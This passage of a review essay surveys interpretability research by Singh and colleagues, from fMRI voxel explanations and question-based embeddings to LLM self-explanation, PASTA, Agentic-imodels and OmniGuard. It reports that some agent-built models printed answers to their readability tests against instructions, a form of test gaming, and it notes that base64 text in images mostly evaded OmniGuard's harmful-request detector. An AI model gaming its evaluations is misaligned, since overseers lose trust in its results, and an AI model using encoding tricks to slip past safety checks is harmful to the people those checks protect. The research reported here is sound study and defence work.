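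Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more strongly to their own paragraph. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, compared with an estimated maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels. This is much better evidence than a SASC score, because the researchers chose the text in advance and measured the brain itself. But many voxels also responded to paragraphs on related subjects, so the result doesn't show that each voxel has one meaning. A voxel labelled "directions" might respond to "locations" too.

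The failures seem to come mostly from the prediction formulas, because the paragraphs matched their explanations and the formulas predicted strong responses to them. Explanations worked better where two formulas, built from different LLMs, agreed about a voxel. Researchers can use this agreement to discard doubtful explanations before paying for a scan.

The team also tried to distinguish three brain regions that all respond to places. Paragraphs written for any one of them activated all three, so the team searched for explanations that would activate one region but not the other two. "Location names" worked for one region and "unappetizing foods" for another, while "spatial positioning & directions" still activated all three. The food result is odd because the same region had responded to descriptions of scenes and settings. It suggests that an explanation can distinguish a region from its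 neighbours without summarizing well what the region does.

A search for new specialised areas in the front of the brain gave uneven results. In one person, 47 of 73 candidate areas responded significantly to their paragraphs, but in the other only 21 of 128 did. Some of the responsive areas were in similar places in both people, including one that responded to descriptions of someone noticing or recognising another person.

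Antonello and colleagues give "birthdays" as an example of an explanation that is probably too narrow. They doubt that the brain has a birthday area and suggest that the voxel responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. They also warn that different prediction formulas could lead to different but equally valid explanations.

### Representing text as answers to questions

These explanations come after someone has fitted a black-box formula, but question-answering embeddings (QA-Emb) make the formula readable from the start. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and in most embeddings the individual numbers have no obvious meaning. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) made each number the answer to a yes/no question about the text.

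For the phrase "we reached the station just before nine", an LLM would answer yes to "Does the input mention time?" and "Does the input mention a specific location?", and no to "Does the input include dialogue?". The embedding is then [1, 1, 0]. If a voxel has weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three questions, its predicted response is 0.5, most of which comes from the location question.

Formally, the aim is to find the set of questions Q and the weights θ that minimise

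Σᵢ ‖Yᵢ − θᵀv_Q(Xᵢ)‖ + λ‖θ‖₂,

where Xᵢ is a piece of text, v_Q(Xᵢ) its list of answers and Yᵢ the measured brain response. The number λ controls how strongly the method discourages large weights. Nobody can search through every possible question, so the researchers had GPT-4 write 674 of them and used a standard statistical procedure to remove the redundant and uninformative ones.

The full set of questions predicted brain responses with an average correlation of 0.116. This was 5% better than BERT and 7% worse than the best model based on LLaMA, a family of larger LLMs. The paper reports a 26% improvement over Eng1000, an established readable model with 985 features, but the averages in one of its tables (0.114 and 0.097) give only about 18%. In one person, 29 questions were enough to beat Eng1000, with a correlation of 0.122 compared with 0.118. These correlations are low, partly because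 they average over the whole cortex, including areas that have little to do with language.

The method takes a lot of computation because the LLM must answer every question about every piece of text. The training stories contained about 154,000 ten-word passages, so 674 questions required over 100 million answers. Benara and colleagues reduced the computation by distillation, training a small network to give all 674 answers at once. Its answers matched the LLM's 88.5% of the time. The average correlation hardly changed when they used the small network's probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

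Wrong answers are a more serious problem for interpretation. On 54 test datasets the LLMs were fairly accurate on average, but they did little better than chance on "Is the input about math research?", answering yes to texts from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry. Such answers might still help with prediction, but a reader would draw the wrong conclusion from the question. The brain study used simpler questions and much shorter texts, which should have reduced these errors.

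Correlations between questions can also make the weights misleading. A passage that mentions a specific location will often describe a physical setting too. When two questions get nearly the same answers, moving weight from one to the other has little effect on the predictions. A small weight therefore doesn't prove that a brain region doesn't respond to the subject of the question. Removing redundant questions helps, but the ones that remain may still overlap.

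QA-Emb was less successful at finding documents. On a small search task it scored 0.45, where 1 means that the right document always comes first. BM-25, an old method that matches words, scored 0.77, and the two together scored 0.80. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) treats the choice of questions as critical. It builds on a 2025 method that groups similar texts and has an LLM write questions to tell the groups apart. That method made question-based embeddings comparable to black-box ones.

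### Thirty-five questions about the brain

In *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) treated each question about a language input as a small scientific theory. For example, if part of the brain responds to language about time, the answers to "Does the input mention time?" should help predict its activity. The researchers started with 606 questions, some written by hand and the rest by GPT-4, and selected 35 that were useful and varied.

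The 35-question model reached a correlation of 0.097, 13.9% better than Eng1000. The researchers then tested it on the three original people and five new ones, and it outperformed a LLaMA-based model by an average of 12.0%. With only 75 minutes of training data, it outperformed the best rival by 43.4%.

A reviewer writing in *Open reviews* in April 2026 accepts that the model performs about as well as the LLM-based ones but doubts that it is better. LLaMA did clearly better for one of the three original participants. For another, the 35 questions lost their advantage when the comparison used all voxels instead of a compressed version of the scans. LLaMA also received only ten words at a time, which the reviewer considers a handicap. The 43.4% improvement looks smaller in absolute terms, a rise from about 0.015 to about 0.025 by the reviewer's reading of a graph. The researchers had also picked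 the 35 questions using the full training data, so the test with 75 minutes of data indirectly relied on more data than that.

The reviewer suggests comparing the questions with an LLM embedding reduced to 35 numbers. If the embedding did equally well with little data, the advantage would come from the model's small size, not its readability.

For each question, the model also gives a map of the brain showing where that question's weight is high. Singh and his co-authors compared these maps with a database that combines results from many earlier fMRI studies. They found matches for 27 of the questions, and 26 of the 27 maps correlated positively with the earlier findings. The average correlation was only 0.17, although many of the matches were imprecise. They also compared maps from different people, which had an average correlation of 0.30.

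They also used the story method from the 2024 study to test the maps in new scans of one person, reusing some earlier scans where the subject matched. For 33 of the 35 questions, the map correlated positively with the measured responses. The average correlation was 0.16 over the whole cortex and 0.43 in the 1% of voxels that the model predicted best. Even in those voxels, only 8 questions gave a statistically significant result on their own. The maps therefore seem broadly right, but the evidence for most individual maps is weak.

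The reviewer's deeper objection is that good predictions don't show that the brain itself uses these 35 categories, because other sets of features could predict the same activity equally well and give quite different maps. Some maps are hard to interpret at all. For example, visual areas had positive weights for questions about texture and introspection, although the people were only listening to stories.

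Singh and colleagues also applied the 35 questions to electrocorticography (ECoG), which records from electrodes placed directly on the brain and tracks much faster changes in activity than fMRI. The data came from 1,268 electrodes in nine people who listened to the same half-hour podcast. The researchers had the LLM answer each question for single words and for text spans of two longer lengths, which gave 105 features. They also added measurements of the sound.

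According to the paper's abstract, the question model outperforms existing models on both kinds of recording. For ECoG, however, the results section describes the combined model as roughly matching one based on the LLM GPT-2 XL at many time points. According to the reviewer, the questions ranked among the weakest models without the sound measurements. The success with fMRI therefore carries over only partly to ECoG. Other researchers have begun to build on the work. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses the published answers to the 35 questions as the baseline for its own readable model of brain responses.

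### A readable next-word predictor

In the brain studies, an LLM writes the explanations or answers the questions. The Generalized Induction Head, which Singh and his co-authors presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, predicts the next word, as an LLM does, but in a form that people can read.

Its name refers to a component that researchers have found inside language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head as a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes the word that followed it more likely to come next. If an article has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, the induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace".

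A reader can easily check a prediction made this way by going back to the earlier passage. However, the basic rule does not help with a word that is new to the text, and it will be wrong if the second Ada is a different person.

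## Views on interpretability, and models built for AI agents to read

Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* that researchers should expect much more from an explanation because an LLM can answer a reader's follow-up questions, unlike a list of word scores or a decision tree. This is a position paper and reports no new experiments.

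### What LLMs add to explanation

Singh and colleagues keep the 2019 definition of interpretability and apply it both to explaining LLMs and to using LLMs to explain data. They see two new opportunities, plain-language explanations and dialogue. Users can ask "Why didn't you answer with (A)?" and get a reply in words, and an LLM may also be able to describe patterns in material that people can't easily read, such as DNA. On dialogue, the paper cites interviews in which doctors and policymakers strongly preferred explanations they could question. Dialogue also breaks a long explanation into separate LLM calls that an auditor can check individually.

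They put hallucination first among the dangers, meaning an explanation that is wrong or has no basis in the evidence. The second is the size of LLMs, since nobody can inspect tens of billions of parameters. Companies also often sell access to an LLM without releasing its weights, which rules out many methods.

Their research priorities follow from this. They want more reliable explanations, because a small change in a prompt's wording can completely change an LLM's output, and because LLMs often give explanations that contradict their own answers to related questions. They also want LLMs to explain datasets by suggesting hypotheses for researchers to test, and to give explanations that users can question. They hope LLMs will soon offer "the holy grail of interpretability", explanations that reliably convey extremely complex information. On Bluesky, Singh describes himself as "Seeking superhuman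 explanations."

The paper keeps Singh's earlier preference for practical tests. Its ideal test is whether people who use an explanation in a real setting get better results. It also warns that an LLM judge may score its own output too generously.

### Whether an LLM can explain itself

Advait Sarkar, also at Microsoft Research, doubts that an LLM's account of its own answer is an explanation. Suppose an LLM names Paris as the capital of France and the user asks why. Sarkar argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) that the LLM runs again and predicts text that suits the new question. If it has no access to the weights, training data or internal activity that produced "Paris", it cannot report them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't solve the problem.

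Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to explain. He gives the example of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. Sarkar suggests that an LLM state that it can't explain its own behaviour and then offer arguments for and against its answer, which could still help users think critically.

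Singh and colleagues concede much of this. They call an LLM's plain-language explanations "extremely susceptible to hallucination", especially when it writes them after its answer, and they discuss three remedies. The LLM can write out its reasoning before answering, so that the answer follows from it. It can look up documents, so that a reader can see what evidence it had. Researchers can also test the explanation, as iPrompt does when it checks whether a description helps an LLM predict the data.

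The first remedy, written reasoning, is only partial, since they accept that it is not always faithful either. Testing works best when the LLM is explaining a dataset or the brain. If new scans confirm that a voxel responds to food preparation, it doesn't matter how the LLM came up with the phrase. Researchers need a different test when the LLM is explaining itself.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide one. An LLM decides, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second LLM then predicts what the first will decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

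(A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A is the share of correct predictions. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

Across 18 LLMs and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. An LLM's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other LLMs that had given the same answer, even when those LLMs were stronger. This suggests that an LLM has some information about itself that an outsider lacks, which counts against the strongest form of Sarkar's claim. But an explanation can help predict behaviour without describing the computation behind it, so Sarkar may still be right about the mechanism.

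Depending on the LLM, about 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predicting LLMs into giving the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 controlled a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

Sarkar contrasts self-explanations with methods based on a model's actual processes, but those methods can mislead too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper warns that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

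### Whether interpretation can improve a model

Singh sets a practical test for such methods in his lecture slides, *LLMs & Interpretability*, which are undated but cite work from 2025. He asks whether interpretation can help to "steer, edit, prune, or generally improve models reliably". He adds that prompting is "a very strong baseline", so a method that works on an LLM's internals has to do better than telling the LLM what to do.

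Singh is wary of sparse autoencoders, a popular method that trains a second network to rewrite an LLM's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature will have a clear meaning. Singh notes that the method makes things "seem interpretable" and lists three critical papers from 2025. Judging by their titles, one found that even simple baselines steer LLMs better, another that the method can "interpret" networks with random weights, and the third that two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. The third finding resembles Singh's warning about unstable decision trees.

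*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, lists several successes of interpretability, including a 2013 method that helped its inventors find a leading image classifier, and new language-model designs inspired by the discovery of induction heads. Singh, however, asks for methods that improve models reliably, and a list of successes doesn't show that these do.

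Singh had already helped develop a method that beat prompting. PASTA, introduced in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023), lets users highlight part of a prompt, much as a writer uses bold type. It adjusts attention heads, the components of an LLM that determine how much weight each word gets. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the weight of every word outside the highlighted part by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If the highlighted words had 10% of a head's attention before, they now have about 92% (0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01)).

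The researchers selected the heads by steering each one on its own in four tasks and keeping those that ranked near the top in all of them. Steering every head at once made the LLM do worse than it did with an ordinary prompt.

The tasks included answering in a set format and accepting a changed fact. On LLaMA-7B, PASTA's average score was 95.5%, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary prompt and 73.5% for a prompt with three worked examples. The 22% improvement in the paper's abstract is the difference, in percentage points, between PASTA and the prompt with worked examples. When the researchers chose the heads without using the test task, PASTA still scored 85.9%. Putting asterisks around the important text, as a person might, lowered the score to 49.4%.

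These averages don't show how poorly PASTA did on the other LLM, GPT-J. With PASTA, GPT-J produced output in the required format 91.5% of the time but gave the right answer only 18.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% with worked examples.

PASTA also needs someone to mark the important passage, as *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) points out. Both LLMs tested were small and are now old, so current ones may gain much less. PASTA steered them better than prompting in most of the tests, but this is little evidence of the value of explanations, because the researchers kept certain heads when steering them worked and did not need to know what the heads do.

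### Agentic-imodels

In May 2026, Singh turned to explanations for AI agents, which are LLMs that carry out multi-step tasks by running code and using other tools. These agents now do much of the work in data analysis. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that agents still use tools designed for people, such as charts, which may be hard for agents to read. The researchers had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, invent models that other agents could read more easily.

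The coding agent edits one Python file that defines how a type of model fits data, makes predictions and prints a description of itself. A program scores each new version on prediction and readability, and the agent uses the scores to decide what to try next. For prediction, the program fits the model to 65 datasets and ranks its errors against those of other models. For readability, it fits the model to artificial data and gives only the printed description to an LLM, usually GPT-4o, which must answer questions about the model. This measures simulatability with an LLM as the reader.

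Suppose the description is

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01.

In one question, the LLM must give the model's prediction when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. It passes if its answer is close enough to 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. In a harder question, the LLM must work backwards from a prediction of 8.95 to find x₀ = (8.95 − 0.01)/2.98 = 3. Across all the models, the LLM passed a basic test of the first kind 90% of the time, but one of the second kind only 25%.

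The coding agent's scores came from 43 of the 200 tests, and the researchers held out the other 157 to check the results. This check was necessary because some models printed answers to the 43 tests in their descriptions, which the instructions forbade. These models did much worse on the held-out tests.

The best predictor among the existing models was TabPFN, a neural network for tables. Its average rank was 0.16, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1, but GPT-4o passed only 17% of the held-out tests when reading its description. HingeEBM, one of the new models, had an average rank of 0.19 and a pass rate of 71%. Linear regression was almost as readable, with a pass rate of 69%, but predicted far less well, so the main gain was in accuracy.

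HingeEBM achieves this partly by omitting parts of the model from its printed description. It first fits a formula made of straight-line segments. If a clear pattern remains in the errors, it fits a second, more complex model to them and adds the two predictions. The description leaves out the second model and reduces the segments to one slope per input. In one demonstration, the true effect of x₂ was 1.5x₂ above zero and 0.3x₂ below it, but HingeEBM printed about 1.54x₂ for both. When x₂ is −2, the printed effect is about −3.1, but the true effect is −0.6. The description is also headed "Ridge Regression", which is a different method.

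HingeEBM is therefore closer to a black box with a post hoc explanation than to an interpretable model. The tests would catch some misleading descriptions, because they compare the LLM's answers with the model's predictions or with the true pattern. But they use small artificial problems, where the hidden model may have little effect on the predictions. The accuracy score comes from other datasets, where that effect may be larger, and nobody measured how faithful the printed formula is on them. A decision tree with four leaves also had a pass rate of 71%, but its rank was only 0.59.

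### LLMs as readers and judges

Using an LLM as the reader makes sense because agents are the intended audience, but the result depends on which LLM reads the description. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, HingeEBM's score fell to 50%. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the description lacked the information, while GPT-4o sometimes guessed and was occasionally right. The two LLMs still largely agreed on which models were more readable (a correlation of 0.83). When GPT-5.4 also guided the search, the best new models scored between 71% and 73%, slightly above linear regression at 69%.

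The researchers also tested whether the new models help agents analyse data. They used BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an analysis by human experts. GPT-4o scored the agents' analyses from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity by comparing them with the experts' analyses.

| Agent | Standard tools | With Agentic-imodels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% |
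| Copilot CLI (Sonnet 4.5) | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% |
| Codex (GPT-5.3) | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% |

When the researchers recommended imodels or a similar package in the same words, the two Copilot agents' scores barely changed and Codex gained less than 3%, so the gains don't come merely from telling an agent to use a particular package. The paper reports an improvement on all 13 datasets for every agent, but its detailed results show one small drop, from 7.9 to 7.7. The strongest agent gained least, so newer agents may gain little.

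Using GPT-4o as a judge is harder to defend than using it as a reader, because as a judge it replaces a human expert. GPT-4o also guided most of the searches that produced the models, so it may favour analyses built on descriptions that suit it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias, but argue that judging is easier when there are experts' analyses to compare with. They say it is unclear whether people would find the new models readable, and leave that to future user studies. The work therefore doesn't yet meet the 2024 position paper's standard of better results for people in a real setting.

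A Carnegie Mellon study from October 2026 avoids LLM judges altogether. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, had an LLM write the model itself, one rule at a time. Their program, CLIPPER, shows the LLM up to 100 labelled examples and asks for a rule in code. It then scores the rule on all the training data, shifts weight to the examples that the rules so far handle badly, and asks for another. Each rule gets a weight of

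½ log((p + ε)/(q + ε)),

where p and q are the total weights of the positive and negative examples that the rule covers, and ε is a small constant. A rule with p = 0.18 and q = 0.02 gets a weight of about 1.1. To make a prediction, CLIPPER adds up the weights of the rules that apply, plus a constant.

With 1,200 training examples from each of seven datasets, CLIPPER's average error was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for a conventional rule search that saw samples of the same size. With 2,000 examples, a conventional search that used all of them did slightly better than CLIPPER. On text, CLIPPER's lead was much larger, with an error of 16.4% compared with 26.0%. It also beat the best older method on text, a tree with hierarchical shrinkage from Singh's imodels package. Part of the advantage seems to come from what the LLM already knows, because CLIPPER's error rose from 22.7% to 23.8% when the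 researchers replaced meaningful names in the tables with arbitrary ones.

CLIPPER typically produced about 5 to 14 rules, and a reader can see every rule that affects a prediction, which is a clear advantage over HingeEBM. However, Kumar and colleagues measured error and the number of rules, and did not test whether a person or an LLM could answer questions about the model. The two studies' accuracy figures also aren't comparable, because CLIPPER mostly classifies examples and the Agentic-imodels predict numbers.

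### AI safety

AI safety takes up little space in these papers. The 2024 position paper mentions safety and alignment among the reasons to audit LLMs. Agentic-imodels suggests, in a single clause of its introduction, that better data-analysis agents may help with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check.

OmniGuard deals with safety more directly. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, with Singh as the last author, set out to detect harmful requests that slip past an LLM's safeguards because they are in a rare language, a cipher, an image or a recording. They looked for a layer of the LLM where a sentence and its translation produce similar internal activity. For each layer they computed

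U = (average similarity of translated pairs) − (average similarity of unrelated pairs),

and chose the layer with the highest U. They then trained a small classifier to recognise harmful requests from the activity in that layer. Because the LLM computes this activity anyway, OmniGuard was about 120 times faster than the fastest rival.

On 13 sets of text prompts, OmniGuard averaged about 85.6% accuracy. The abstract reports an improvement of 11.57% over the strongest rival, which matches its lead over PolyGuard. But another rival, a version of AegisGuard, averaged about 80.4% on the same sets, so the real lead is about 5 percentage points.

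OmniGuard needs access to an LLM's internals, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. It also depends on the LLM understanding the request. It caught nearly all harmful requests in pictures of rotated or mirrored text, but only 0.4% of those in pictures of base64-encoded text.
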